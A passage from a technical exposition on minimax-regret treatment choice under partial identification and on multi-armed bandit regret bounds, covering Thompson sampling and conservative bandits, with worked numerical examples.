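When sampling noise is the only source of uncertainty, there is almost no reason to split patients between the two treatments. Manski applies a theorem of Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin to a trial in which each patient either recovers or doesn't, and every result is observed. If welfare is linear, the only rules worth considering give everyone the new treatment when recoveries exceed some threshold and everyone the known treatment when they fall below it, so a split is possible only when recoveries exactly equal the threshold.

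Testing the new treatment on even one patient changes the answer. Suppose the existing treatment cures half of all patients, and the new one's cure rate $\beta$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Without data, the formula gives an even split and a maximum regret of 1/4. Now suppose one patient tries the new treatment, and the planner gives it to everyone if that patient recovers and to nobody otherwise. If $\beta$ is above 1/2, the planner wrongly rejects the treatment with probability $1-\beta$ and loses $\beta - 1/2$, so the average regret is $(1-\beta)(\beta-1/2)$, which is at most 1/16. The same limit holds when $\beta$ is below 1/2, and no rule based on this one result has a lower maximum regret.

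Manski suggests two readings of this contrast. Even small experiments may change what a planner should do, or averaging regret over all the samples that might have occurred may be a less natural extension of minimax regret than it looks. The single-patient case supports the second reading. After one recovery, $\beta$ could still be any number above zero, so the formula applied to those bounds would still recommend an even split. The threshold rule has a low average regret because the patient might have failed to recover, which gives little reassurance to a planner who has just seen a recovery and is about to treat a whole country.

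### Trials with missing people

Real trials combine noise with partial identification. Stoye (2007) solves a case with both in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*. A planner uses a trial with $N$ subjects to compare two treatments, neither well understood. The subjects represent only a fraction $p$ of the population. The rest, such as people who would never volunteer for a trial, may respond in any way.

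If the trial represents everyone, the planner should simply adopt the treatment with the higher success rate and split evenly in a tie. If it represents half the population or less, the planner should give treatment 1 to the share

$$\frac12 + \frac{p}{2(1-p)}\,(\bar y_1 - \bar y_0),$$

where $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_0$ are the success rates in the trial. If the trial represents half the population and the rates are 70 and 40 percent, treatment 1 goes to 65 percent of people.

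Between these cases, a planner who minimises maximum regret chooses at random between adopting the better performer outright and using the sharing formula, capped at 0 and 1. The probability of each depends on whether noise or missing data is the bigger problem. In a small trial, noise matters more, and the planner always adopts the better performer if few enough people are missing. By Stoye's formula, the planner can ignore a missing share of up to about 29 percent with 10 subjects, 11 percent with 100, and 4 percent with 1,000.

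As the trial grows, maximum regret falls to $(1-p)/2$ at a finite number of subjects and then stays there. With 10 percent of people missing, it reaches 5 percentage points at 127 subjects. In the worst case, the two treatments do equally well among the people the trial represents, while everyone else would succeed under one treatment and fail under the other. The planner then has to guess which treatment suits that group, however large the trial is. Outside the worst case, when one treatment is clearly better among the people the trial represents, a larger trial still makes a mistake less likely.

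The result implies that a planner who uses minimax regret and doesn't know $p$ must assume the lowest value $p$ might have. If that value is zero, the planner must ignore the trial results and split the population evenly. Critics usually fault maximin for ignoring results in this way, but minimax regret has the same fault here.

### Borrowing evidence from other countries

Another kind of partial identification arises when a country must decide whether to adopt a policy that only other countries have tried. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye study this case in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023, revised 2025). The more the countries differ, the more the policy's effect at home may differ from its effect abroad. The paper applies three standard criteria and finds problems with all of them.

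The weakest criterion is *admissibility*. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. With noise alone, this eliminates everything except threshold rules. Under partial identification it eliminates nothing, not even the rule of adopting the policy when the foreign results are bad and rejecting it when they are good. Suppose some rival rule never did worse than the original. For a whole range of true effects abroad, the effect at home could be positive or negative. If the rival gave the policy to more people on average, it would do worse wherever the home effect was negative, and if it gave the policy to fewer, it would do worse wherever the effect was positive. Both rules must therefore give the policy to the same number of people on average throughout the range. When estimates have normally distributed errors, only identical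 rules can do this, so no such rival exists. The proof needs an assumption of this kind about the errors, and Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example with bounded errors in which another rule beats an even split.

Maximin fails in the opposite way, by recommending one action regardless of the evidence. In the country example, the status quo has a known effect of zero, and any rule other than always keeping it loses something, on average, in some environment where the policy is harmful. Under maximin, the government should therefore keep the status quo however many countries report success, so the fallback hardly serves as a hedge. Manski had found that maximin also ignores the evidence in ordinary trials, so partial identification is not the only cause.

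Minimax regret does use the evidence, but when doubt about the extrapolation is large relative to the noise, it has many optimal rules, which can lead to different decisions. In one of the paper's examples, the nearest country's estimate has a standard error of 3.9, and the effect at home may differ from the true effect there by up to 18.75. Under one optimal rule, the share of the population that receives the policy rises in a straight line from 0 at an estimate of about −18.75 to 1 at about +18.75. Under another, the share follows an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1. With an estimate of 20, the effect at home appears to lie between 1.25 and 38.75, so the policy looks beneficial across that whole range. The straight-line rule gives it to everyone, but the S-shaped rule withholds it from about 8 percent of people.

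Both rules have their largest regret when the true effect in the nearest country is zero. Each then gives the policy to half the population on average, and regret can reach half of 18.75. Many rules tie because their behavior elsewhere doesn't affect the maximum as long as regret stays below that figure. A rule can also ignore some useful evidence without raising its maximum regret. Both rules ignore a second country that is almost as similar to the home country as the nearest one and has a more precise estimate, with a standard error of 2.4.

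Montiel Olea and colleagues favour the straight-line rule because it splits the population over the narrowest range of estimates. Another attraction is that the share matches Manski's fraction as the noise vanishes. With $W = 0$, $L = e-k$ and $U = e+k$, that fraction is $(e+k)/2k$, where $e$ is the estimate and $k$ the largest possible difference between the countries. If the estimate is two standard errors above zero, the government should, under this rule, adopt the policy fully until $k$ exceeds about 2.1 standard errors, and hedge beyond that. At that point the estimated range already extends slightly below zero.

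These results treat the noise as fixed, but it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* instead lets the noise and the width of the bounds shrink together, so that both still matter in the limit.

Exact solutions of this kind are rare, and for most problems a planner would need a computer to find a solution. For success-or-failure outcomes, *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) gives a method that approximates the possible environments with a finite list. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) search for the best random choice among a menu of simple rules. They test their algorithm on a version of the country problem with a standard error of 1 and $k = 2$, where the lowest possible maximum regret is exactly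 1. From 500 all-or-nothing thresholds, the algorithm finds a mixture in about 30 seconds on a laptop and estimates the minimum as 1.0033. Drawing a threshold at random makes the chance of adoption rise gradually with the estimate, much as under the straight-line rule.

The algorithm can also choose where to run an experiment when the results must guide policy at many sites. Researchers often pick the site at random, but giving every site the same chance is usually not close to optimal. When one site is the most similar to all the others, it should get nearly all the probability. Randomizing among sites helps only when different sites would be the wrong choice in different environments.

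### Disliking large regrets

All these rules minimise average regret over the samples that might occur. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, change that criterion and find rules that treat only part of the population, even when the data identify everything. They imagine a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success counts as +1, a failure as −1, and the status quo as 0. The usual rule treats everyone, but would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. The rule that minimises the worst-case average of *squared* regret treats 54 percent of people, or 46 percent if that one result changes.

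The reason is easiest to see with two possible environments. Suppose that the treatment is better than the status quo by $\tau$ with probability $\pi$, and otherwise worse by $\tau$. If a fraction $f$ receives it, the average squared regret is

$$\pi(1-f)^2\tau^2 + (1-\pi)f^2\tau^2,$$

which is smallest at $f = \pi$. Without the squares the expression is a straight line in $f$, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. Squaring makes the first few people on the less promising treatment almost free. Moving 1 percent of the population off a treatment that turns out to be better adds only $0.0001\tau^2$ to squared regret, while if the treatment turns out to be worse, the same move reduces squared regret by about $0.02\tau^2$.

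This also changes the Bayesian's answer, since minimising squared regret usually means splitting the population between the treatments. In the two-environment case, the share on each treatment equals the probability that it is better. Thompson proposed this kind of matching for repeated choices, where it helps with learning, but here it is optimal even though there is nothing left to learn.

The hedge raises average regret but makes very large regret less likely. In a simulation where the treatment's true effect is 1 and the planner sees a single estimate with a standard error of 1, the usual rule has an average regret of 0.159 and a 16 percent chance of a regret of 1, the largest possible. The rule of Kitagawa and colleagues has an average regret of 0.209 and a 1.4 percent chance of a regret above 0.95.

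Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on why the planner dislikes large regrets. Squaring regret puts extra weight on falling far short of the best possible result, even when the people affected are doing well. A planner who mainly worries about people ending up badly off would do better to use a concave welfare function, as Manski does. The split under squared regret shrinks as data accumulate and $\pi$ approaches 0 or 1, but a split caused by partial identification can remain however large the sample becomes.

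### When everyone must share one policy

Splitting a population requires that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Manski gives climate policy as a case where this fails. Governments could impose different emissions rules on different firms and households, but everyone would still live with the same climate. A moderate emissions target doesn't solve the problem, because it is a third policy with its own uncertain results, which need not lie halfway between those of doing little and doing a lot.

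If the planner must choose one treatment for everyone, maximum regret is $U-W$ for the old one and $W-L$ for the new one. A planner minimising maximum regret would then choose the new treatment only if the midpoint of its range, $(L+U)/2$, is above $W$. A school district would keep its existing curriculum, because the midpoint of 0 and 4 is 2, which is below 2.7. Its maximum regret would be 1.3 grades per student, compared with 0.88 when it can split the first cohort. It would also see no results from the programme, so the bounds would stay the same and every later cohort would receive the existing curriculum. This would happen even if the programme would have raised the average to 3.1.

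## Two arms with nearly equal earnings

A decision maker who picks one arm per round can get stuck on a fallback, as the school district did with its existing curriculum. Suppose one arm is a safe fallback with a known mean of 0.5. The other has a mean of 0.4 in the bad environment and 0.6 in the good one, and each result includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Statisticians call this a one-armed bandit problem because only one arm has an unknown mean.

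The gap is 0.1 in both environments, so each round on the wrong arm loses 0.1 on average. If the decision maker could never learn, Manski's formula would put half the weight on each arm, since (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.5. Regret would then be 0.05 a round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. A policy that learns from each pull of the unknown arm can have far lower regret.

### What an answer costs

Pulls of the known arm add nothing to the KL divergence, like flips of the coin that was fair in both environments. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between the means. Each pull of the unknown arm therefore adds 0.2²/2, or 0.02.

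Pinsker's inequality, which earlier limited how well a hundred coin flips could separate two coins, gives no information once the divergence reaches 2. That happens here after 100 pulls. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still works beyond that point. Suppose the decision maker has to name the environment after seeing the data. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of answering "good" in the bad environment and $\beta$ the probability of answering "bad" in the good one. With $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$ defined as in the two-point bound,

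$$\alpha+\beta \;\ge\; \sum_x \min\{P_1(x),P_2(x)\} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(\sum_x \sqrt{P_1(x)P_2(x)}\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, e^{-\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first step holds because, whatever the data, the answer is wrong in one of the environments. The second uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the fact that the larger of the two probabilities, summed over all data, is at most 2. The third follows from Jensen's inequality.

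The two error probabilities can sum to 0.05 or less only if $\tfrac12 e^{-0.02n} \le 0.05$, which requires $n \ge \ln(10)/0.02$, or about 115 pulls. Those pulls cause a regret of 11.5 in the bad environment and none in the good one, where the unknown arm is better.

A real test needs more than 115 pulls, since the inequality only gives a minimum. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor of 1/2 to about 0.69, which raises the minimum to 131. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, measures the overlap between the environments with the square-root sum from the middle of the proof instead of the KL divergence. This raises the minimum to 233 if the number of pulls is fixed in advance. The best test of that kind compares the average result with 0.5 and needs 384 pulls to bring each error probability down to 2.5 percent.

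Even 384 pulls add little regret over a long horizon. If the decision maker makes them first and then stays with whichever arm the test favours, the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 62 in the bad environment and 24 in the good one. Splitting pulls evenly throughout gives a regret of 500 in both, and never trying the unknown arm gives a regret of 1,000 in the good environment. Still, *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves that with two Gaussian arms, policies that test first and then commit to one arm are suboptimal, whether or not the decision maker knows the gap.

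### More weight on the fallback, a later answer

A cautious decision maker might prefer to test slowly, with most rounds on the known arm. Here is what happens until the unknown arm has had 115 pulls:

| Share of rounds on the known arm | Rounds needed | Regret if the unknown arm is worse | Regret if it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 230 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 90 percent | 1,150 | 11.5 | 103.5 |
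| All | Never | 0 | 0.1 a round, without end |

Using the fallback lowers the loss per round in the bad environment, but the total loss before the environments can be told apart stays the same, because telling them apart takes the same number of pulls of the other arm. In the good environment, the extra rounds on the fallback only add regret. A decision maker who puts 90 percent of rounds on the known arm therefore loses 103.5 in the good environment and saves nothing in the bad one before the two can be told apart.

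Slow testing can still make sense for someone who can't survive a fast run of losses, or when the horizon is too short to tell the environments apart. With only 20 rounds, an even split has a regret of 1 in both environments. By the two-point bound, applied to each round in turn, no policy can bring the larger of the two regrets below about 0.78. Learning helps little over so few rounds, and the hedge from the one-shot case is nearly as good as any other policy.

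### Pulls times divergence

Policies may also change their weights as results come in, and they may have many arms. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive limits for all of them from a single inequality. Let $N_a$ be the number of times a policy pulls arm $a$ in $T$ rounds, and let $\mathrm{KL}_a$ be the divergence that one pull of that arm adds. Let $Z$ be any number between 0 and 1 that can be worked out from the history, such as the share of rounds spent on one arm. Then

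$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}_1[N_a]\,\mathrm{KL}_a \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_1[Z],\,\mathbb{E}_2[Z]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are averages in the two environments and $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and one that does so with probability $q$. In words, if a policy is to behave differently in two environments, its expected pulls times the divergence per pull must exceed a threshold, which rises with the difference in behaviour.

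The proof has two parts. First, the left-hand side equals the divergence between the complete histories. This divergence is a sum over rounds. Given the same past, the policy chooses its next arm in the same way in both environments, so only the results of the pulls contribute to the sum.

Second, no summary of the data can separate two environments better than the data themselves. If $Z$ is either 0 or 1, this gives the right-hand side. If $Z$ is a fraction, we can draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and check whether it falls below $Z$. This happens with probability equal to the average of $Z$, and the random number adds no divergence because its distribution is the same in both environments.

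In the known-arm example, let $Z$ be 1 if the decision maker names the good environment. With error probabilities of 2.5 percent each, the right-hand side is kl(0.025, 0.975), or about 3.48, so the decision maker needs at least 174 pulls on average. Unlike the figure of 384, this bound applies even if the decision maker can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Wald's step-by-step test comes very close to 174.

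### Linear, then logarithmic

The inequality also explains how regret grows over time. Suppose arm $a$ is worse than the best arm, and a second environment differs only in $a$, which is the best arm there. Let $Z$ be the share of rounds that the policy spends on $a$, and let $d$ be the divergence per pull.

Early on, the left-hand side is small because there have been few pulls, so the policy must treat the arm in almost the same way in both environments. Suppose there are $K$ arms and the policy gives the best one at least $1/K$ of the rounds on average, as blind random choice would. In the second environment, $a$ then gets at least $T/K$ pulls. Garivier and colleagues show that in the first environment, where $a$ is a mistake, it still gets at least

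$$\frac{T}{K}\left(1-\sqrt{2Td}\right)$$

pulls. Up to round $1/(8d)$ this is at least half of what blind choice would give it. For two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.49, and otherwise nothing, $d$ is about 0.0002. During the first 625 rounds, at least a quarter of the pulls must therefore go to the worse arm. Regret grows almost in proportion to time.

A transition follows, in which the results begin to separate the arms and the policy moves its weight. In the final phase the policy already knows with high confidence which arm is best, but it can't stop checking. To see why, apply the inequality to the known-arm example, with $N$ for the number of pulls of the unknown arm. A short calculation gives

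$$0.02\;\mathbb{E}_1[N] \;\ge\; \Big(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_1[N]}{T}\Big)\ln\frac{T}{\mathbb{E}_2[T-N]} - \ln 2.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_1[N]$ is the expected number of mistaken rounds in the bad environment, and $\mathbb{E}_2[T-N]$ is the expected number in the good one. Over a million rounds, a policy that makes at most 1,000 mistakes in the good environment must pull the unknown arm about 311 times in the bad one. To make at most 100, it needs about 426 pulls. Each tenfold reduction in mistakes in the good environment requires about 115 more pulls in the bad one.

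To work well in every environment over long horizons, a policy must make mistakes that grow more slowly than any power of $T$ in each one. The logarithm on the right then approaches $\ln T$, so the number of pulls of any worse arm must eventually grow at least as fast as $\ln(T)/d$. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins published this bound in 1985. In the known-arm example, if the unknown arm is worse, each tenfold increase in the horizon eventually adds at least 115 pulls of the unknown arm, or 11.5 in regret.

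### Insurance against the other environment

The decision maker keeps trying the unknown arm because bad luck in the good environment can produce the same results as the bad environment. After 200 disappointing pulls, the unknown arm is probably worse, but if it is actually better, abandoning it loses 0.1 a round for all remaining rounds. Another pull loses 0.1 in the bad environment but lowers the chance of abandoning the better arm in the good one. A longer horizon makes that mistake more harmful, so it justifies more pulls.

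Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, put both sides into one formula. With a gap of $\Delta$, each pull of the unknown arm adds $2\Delta^2$ of divergence. If a policy makes $m$ such pulls on average in the bad environment, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives

$$\text{maximum regret} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(m + \frac{T}{4}\,e^{-2\Delta^2 m}\right).$$

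The first term is the premium, and the second is the remaining uninsured loss. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side has a minimum of 12.3, at about 196 pulls. For a million rounds, the minimum is 23.8, at 426 pulls. The best number of pulls grows with the logarithm of the horizon, so it has no upper limit.

Only the environment where the unknown arm is worse requires this insurance. If the unknown arm is better, the decision maker keeps pulling it, and each pull adds evidence without adding regret. The known arm cannot be better than 0.5, so the decision maker has no reason to keep checking it.

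The Lai-Robbins formula can overstate the number of pulls needed at ordinary horizons. For 10,000 rounds it gives 460 pulls, more than twice the 196 in the calculation above, because it describes a long-run limit that 10,000 rounds are too few to reach. Garivier and colleagues show that the true requirement is lower than the formula's value by a term of order $\ln \ln T$, which becomes negligible relative to that value only very slowly as $T$ grows. Balsubramani finds the same problem in data that include film ratings. Algorithms that match the bound in the long run needed fewer pulls than the formula gives at every horizon he tested.

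### The gap that hurts most

So far the gap has stayed at 0.1. A smaller gap makes the arms harder to tell apart but also makes a mistake less costly, as in the auction example, where a wrong bid lost little. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds:

| Gap | Pulls for an error sum of 0.05 | Regret from those pulls, if the unknown arm is worse | Regret from never trying it, if it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
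| 0.1 | 115 | 11.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.03 | 1,279 | 38 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 11,513 | 115 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,151,293 | 1,151 | 10 |

With a gap of 0.1, the decision maker should clearly test the unknown arm. With a gap of 0.001, testing cannot detect the difference within the horizon, but ignoring the unknown arm loses at most 10. The difficult cases are gaps near 0.01, where testing loses about as much as ignoring the unknown arm. That gap is $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the regret there is about $\sqrt{T}$.

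To turn this into a bound on every policy, let the gap depend on the horizon. Even if the decision maker pulls the unknown arm in all $T$ rounds, the divergence is only $2\Delta^2T$. In each round, the probabilities of picking the wrong arm in the two environments therefore add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-2\Delta^2T}$. The larger of the two regrets is at least their average, so

$$\text{maximum regret} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta T}{4}\,e^{-2\Delta^2T}.$$

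The right-hand side is largest at $\Delta = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$, where it equals about $0.076\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.005, the regret is at least 7.6.

The constant can be improved. For $K$ arms with results between 0 and 1, Garivier and colleagues prove in the same way that every policy has regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ on some problem, if $T$ is at least $K$. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives $\sqrt{KT}/8$ for Gaussian arms with a standard deviation of 1, if the means can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 18.

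The square-root and logarithmic bounds are compatible because they treat the gap differently. Regret eventually grows logarithmically if the gap stays fixed while the horizon grows. With the worst gap for each horizon, the policy never leaves the early phases, and regret grows with the square root of the horizon. Slivkins notes that a worst-case bound like this does not rule out low regret on most problems.

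Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) show in *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem* that, under fairly mild conditions on the allowed pairs of arms, random guessing achieves the minimax regret. For any horizon, there are arms so close together that hardly any policy can improve on guessing, but guessing between them also loses very little. The result is therefore not a good reason to choose at random between arms that might be 0.1 apart.

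Square-root growth in regret is also much better than the result of a single choice when the evidence is the same in both environments. Even at the worst gap, hedging's average regret per round falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the horizon $T$ grows. With no evidence to tell the environments apart, it would stay at half the gap over any horizon.

### Thompson sampling

A policy needs a way to shift its weight between arms as evidence arrives. In 1933, Thompson proposed pulling each arm with the current probability that it is the best one, a method now called Thompson sampling. This is a form of mixing in which Bayes' rule sets the weights. Other algorithms compute the weights from explicit formulas that need no starting probabilities.

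In the known-arm example with even starting odds, the first pull is equally likely to go to either arm. Each result $y$ from the unknown arm changes the natural log of the odds in its favour by $0.2(y-0.5)$. A first result of 1.5 raises the chance of pulling that arm again from 50 to 55 percent. After 115 pulls of the unknown arm in the bad environment, the log odds average −2.3, which corresponds to a 9 percent chance. The results are noisy, however, and one standard deviation either side covers chances from about 1 to 46 percent.

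The fallback therefore gets more weight as evidence against the unknown arm accumulates, which also makes further evidence arrive more slowly. This is usually right, but it leads to high regret after an unlucky start. In the good environment, early results can push the unknown arm's share down to 1 percent, though this happens in at most about one run in a hundred. The next pull of that arm then takes 100 rounds on average, at a regret of about 10, and a single good result barely changes the odds.

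An average over many runs can hide such cases. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) describes earlier findings that algorithms can attain the Lai-Robbins bound on average and still have a non-negligible chance of very large regret. A decision maker who will run the policy only once, with a lot at stake, should probably play the apparently worse arm more often than average regret alone would justify.

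Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on six arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, and averaged the regret over 500 runs. At first the regret grew almost linearly, and it stayed below the logarithmic Lai-Robbins curve except at extremely long horizons. The curve cannot apply early on because it exceeds the largest possible expected regret. For these arms it is about $16.3 \ln T$, or 112 after 1,000 rounds, while pulling the worst arm every time would give an expected regret of only 45.

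Another simulation averaged 1,000 runs with the arms at 0.5 and 0.49. The worse arm received between a quarter and a half of the early pulls, as the theory requires, and this early phase seemed to last longer than the guaranteed 625 rounds. With many arms, the logarithmic phase may never begin in practice.

### How fast to move the weight

At gaps of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, the results never fully show which arm is better, so the policy is still pulling both when the horizon ends. According to *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021), Thompson sampling with Gaussian starting beliefs has a worst-case expected regret close to the lowest possible. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) compares it with UCB, which pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. With two arms this close and a long horizon, UCB gives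 each arm half the pulls in practically every run, while the split under Thompson sampling still varies randomly from run to run.

Regret also depends on the choice of starting beliefs. *Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments* (Wager and Xu, 2021) studies long experiments in which the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the weights change smoothly with the data, as they do under Thompson sampling with moderately firm starting beliefs, the policy is stable but drops a bad arm too slowly. Its regret is then well above that of other policies when the gap is fairly large on this scale.

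Very vague starting beliefs fix this in the two-arm case and bring regret close to the best possible, but Wager and Xu prove that the probability of pulling the better arm can then swing between very high and very low values, even when the gap between the arms is large. These swings hardly matter for a website testing two page layouts, but a hospital might find it hard to defend giving nearly everyone one treatment in the morning and the other in the afternoon. It could reasonably accept some extra regret for a steadier split.

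### When regret stops growing

Regret grows logarithmically because the decision maker needs insurance against settling on the wrong arm, so it can stay bounded if the evidence comes from a source other than insurance pulls. Knowing the size of the gap does not remove the need for these pulls. In the known-arm example, the decision maker knows that the gap is exactly 0.1, but the best number of pulls of the other arm still grows with the horizon. The known arm earns 0.5 a round in both environments, so someone who settles on it cannot tell from the earnings whether that was a mistake.

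Suppose instead that a farmer has two sacks of seed that have lost their labels. One variety has a mean yield of 0.6 and the other 0.5, again with a standard deviation of 1. The gap is still 0.1, but the farmer now also knows the best mean. Bubeck and colleagues give a simple policy for this case. After trying each variety once, the farmer plants the one with the higher average yield so far whenever that average is above 0.55, the midpoint of the two means. Otherwise, the farmer plants each variety once and checks again.

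A farmer who follows this policy won't keep sowing the worse variety indefinitely, because its average settles near 0.5, which is below the midpoint, and the farmer then switches back to the other variety. If the farmer is sowing the better variety, its average settles near 0.6, and there is no reason to check the other because neither can do better than that.

After $s$ pulls, the probability that the worse arm's average is still above the midpoint is at most $e^{-s\Delta^2/8}$, and these probabilities sum to at most $8/\Delta^2$ however long the horizon. The same bound applies to the better arm's average falling below the midpoint. Regret therefore never exceeds $\Delta + 16/\Delta$, which is about 160 for a gap of 0.1. This upper bound is loose, and the matching lower bound over a long horizon is about $1/(4\Delta)$, or 2.5 for the same gap.

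The farmer does not need to know the gap exactly. A positive lower bound $\varepsilon$ is enough, although using it in place of the gap in the simple policy can be very costly. If the gap is 0.1 and the farmer only assumes at least 0.01, the regret guarantee gets worse by a factor of about a hundred. Bubeck and colleagues avoid most of this by mixing. When every arm's average looks too low, their improved policy picks one at random and favours those that fall least short of the best mean. Its regret is at most

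$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\Delta_a + \frac{32}{\Delta_a}\ln\frac{5}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap of arm $a$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 now raises the limit by only about 60 percent.

Bubeck and colleagues also argued that someone who knows only the best mean, with no lower bound on the gap, could not avoid a regret term that grows with $\ln T$. Garivier and colleagues disproved this with an algorithm whose regret stays below a fixed limit of order $\ln(1/\Delta)/\Delta$. Knowing the best mean therefore matters more than knowing the gap, because a decision maker who knows the best mean knows what a good arm looks like. Few decision makers will know it outside cases like the unlabelled sacks.

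Regret also stays bounded if the decision maker sees what both arms would have earned in every round. In the known-arm example, a policy that pulls the unknown arm whenever its average result so far beats the known arm's then has a total regret of about 5 in either environment, even if the rounds never end. Regret grows logarithmically only when the decision maker sees just the results of the arm they pull.

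Side information, which the decision maker observes before each choice, can have a similar effect. *Woodroofe's one-armed bandit problem revisited* (Goldenshluger and Zeevi, 2009) studies a known option against an unknown one whose results also depend on such information, for instance a patient's age. Regret may stay finite or grow at various rates, depending on how the information is distributed. If the new treatment is clearly better for some patients in both environments, for example, a doctor can learn about it by treating those patients, without giving anyone a treatment that looks worse.

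## A firm that must not fall far below its existing strategy

A policy can have low total regret and still lose a lot of money early on. UCB and Thompson sampling try unfamiliar arms most often at the start, when they have the least evidence, and recover the loss over later rounds. A company that pays wages every month may not last that long. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes such a company, the fictional Zonlex, whose engineers have tuned its web page for years. The manager suspects that a different page would bring in more, but Zonlex can't afford to fall more than 10 percent below its current revenue at any time.

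The existing strategy is a safe fallback with a known mean $\mu_0$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of its earnings that the firm can afford to lose. The *earnings floor* is the requirement that, after every round $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t.$$

The firm's *budget* is the left side minus the right side. If the existing strategy earns 0.5 a round and $\alpha$ is 10 percent, the floor rises by 0.45 a round. Each round on the existing strategy adds 0.05 to the budget, and each round on a strategy that earns 0.4 subtracts 0.05.

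The previous section had a known arm at 0.5 and an unknown one at 0.4 or 0.6, and telling the two environments apart took at least 115 pulls. A firm that knows the new strategy earns at least 0.4 can save up for each trial in advance:

| Share it can lose | Rounds on the existing strategy per trial | Rounds until 115 trials | Regret by then, if the new strategy is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 | 115 | 0 |
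| 10 percent | 1 | 230 | 11.5 |
| 5 percent | 3 | 460 | 34.5 |
| 1 percent | 19 | 2,300 | 218.5 |
| 0.1 percent | 199 | 23,000 | 2,288.5 |

A 10 percent floor adds very little regret for this firm. The added regret rises steeply when the floor is below 1 percent, because the budget then grows slowly while each trial uses nearly the full 0.1.

### The pessimistic test

Zonlex has no assurance that a new page will earn at least 0.4. It has to estimate the budget from noisy results, and an optimistic estimate could take it through the floor. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, handles this with four steps in each round:

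1. For every new strategy, compute the average result so far and an interval around it that very probably contains the true mean.
2. Find the strategy whose interval has the highest upper end. This is the one that ordinary UCB would pick.
3. Value every past trial, and the proposed one, at the lower end of its strategy's current interval, or at zero if that end is negative. Add the known earnings from rounds on the existing strategy.
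4. If this pessimistic total is at or above the floor, try the proposed strategy. Otherwise use the existing one for this round.

With $K$ new strategies and noise of standard deviation 1, the interval for a strategy tried $s$ times extends $\sqrt{2\ln(Ks^3/\delta)/s}$ on each side under the simpler of the paper's two formulas. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals contain the true means in every round, and whenever they do, the firm meets the floor.

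Suppose a new strategy has a true mean of 0.6, the 10 percent floor applies, and $\delta$ is 1 in 10,000. At first the lower end is zero, so the firm has to assume that each trial earns nothing, which limits it to one trial every ten rounds. If the average result stays near 0.6, the lower end first rises above zero after about 133 trials, or about 1,330 rounds.

After that, the trials become more frequent. Step 3 also applies the current interval to past trials, so each time the interval narrows, the value of every past trial rises. By about the 800th trial, this increase is enough to allow each further trial, and the firm never needs the existing strategy again. The firm has used it for roughly 1,930 rounds by then, at a regret of 193.

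Ordinary UCB would have had no regret in this environment, because the new strategy's upper confidence bound would have stayed above 0.5 throughout. The floor therefore causes the entire regret of 193. This is far more than the 11.5 in the table because here the firm does not know that the new strategy earns at least 0.4.

### What the floor adds to regret

Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap of new strategy $i$, $\Delta_0$ the gap of the existing one, and $L = 2\ln(KT^3/\delta)$. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the floor holds in every round and regret has two parts, each with a limit. Trying inferior new strategies adds at most $\Delta_i + 4L/\Delta_i$ for each of them, much as under ordinary UCB. The penalty for the floor is at most

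$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(2(K+1) + 6L\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{m_i}\right),$$

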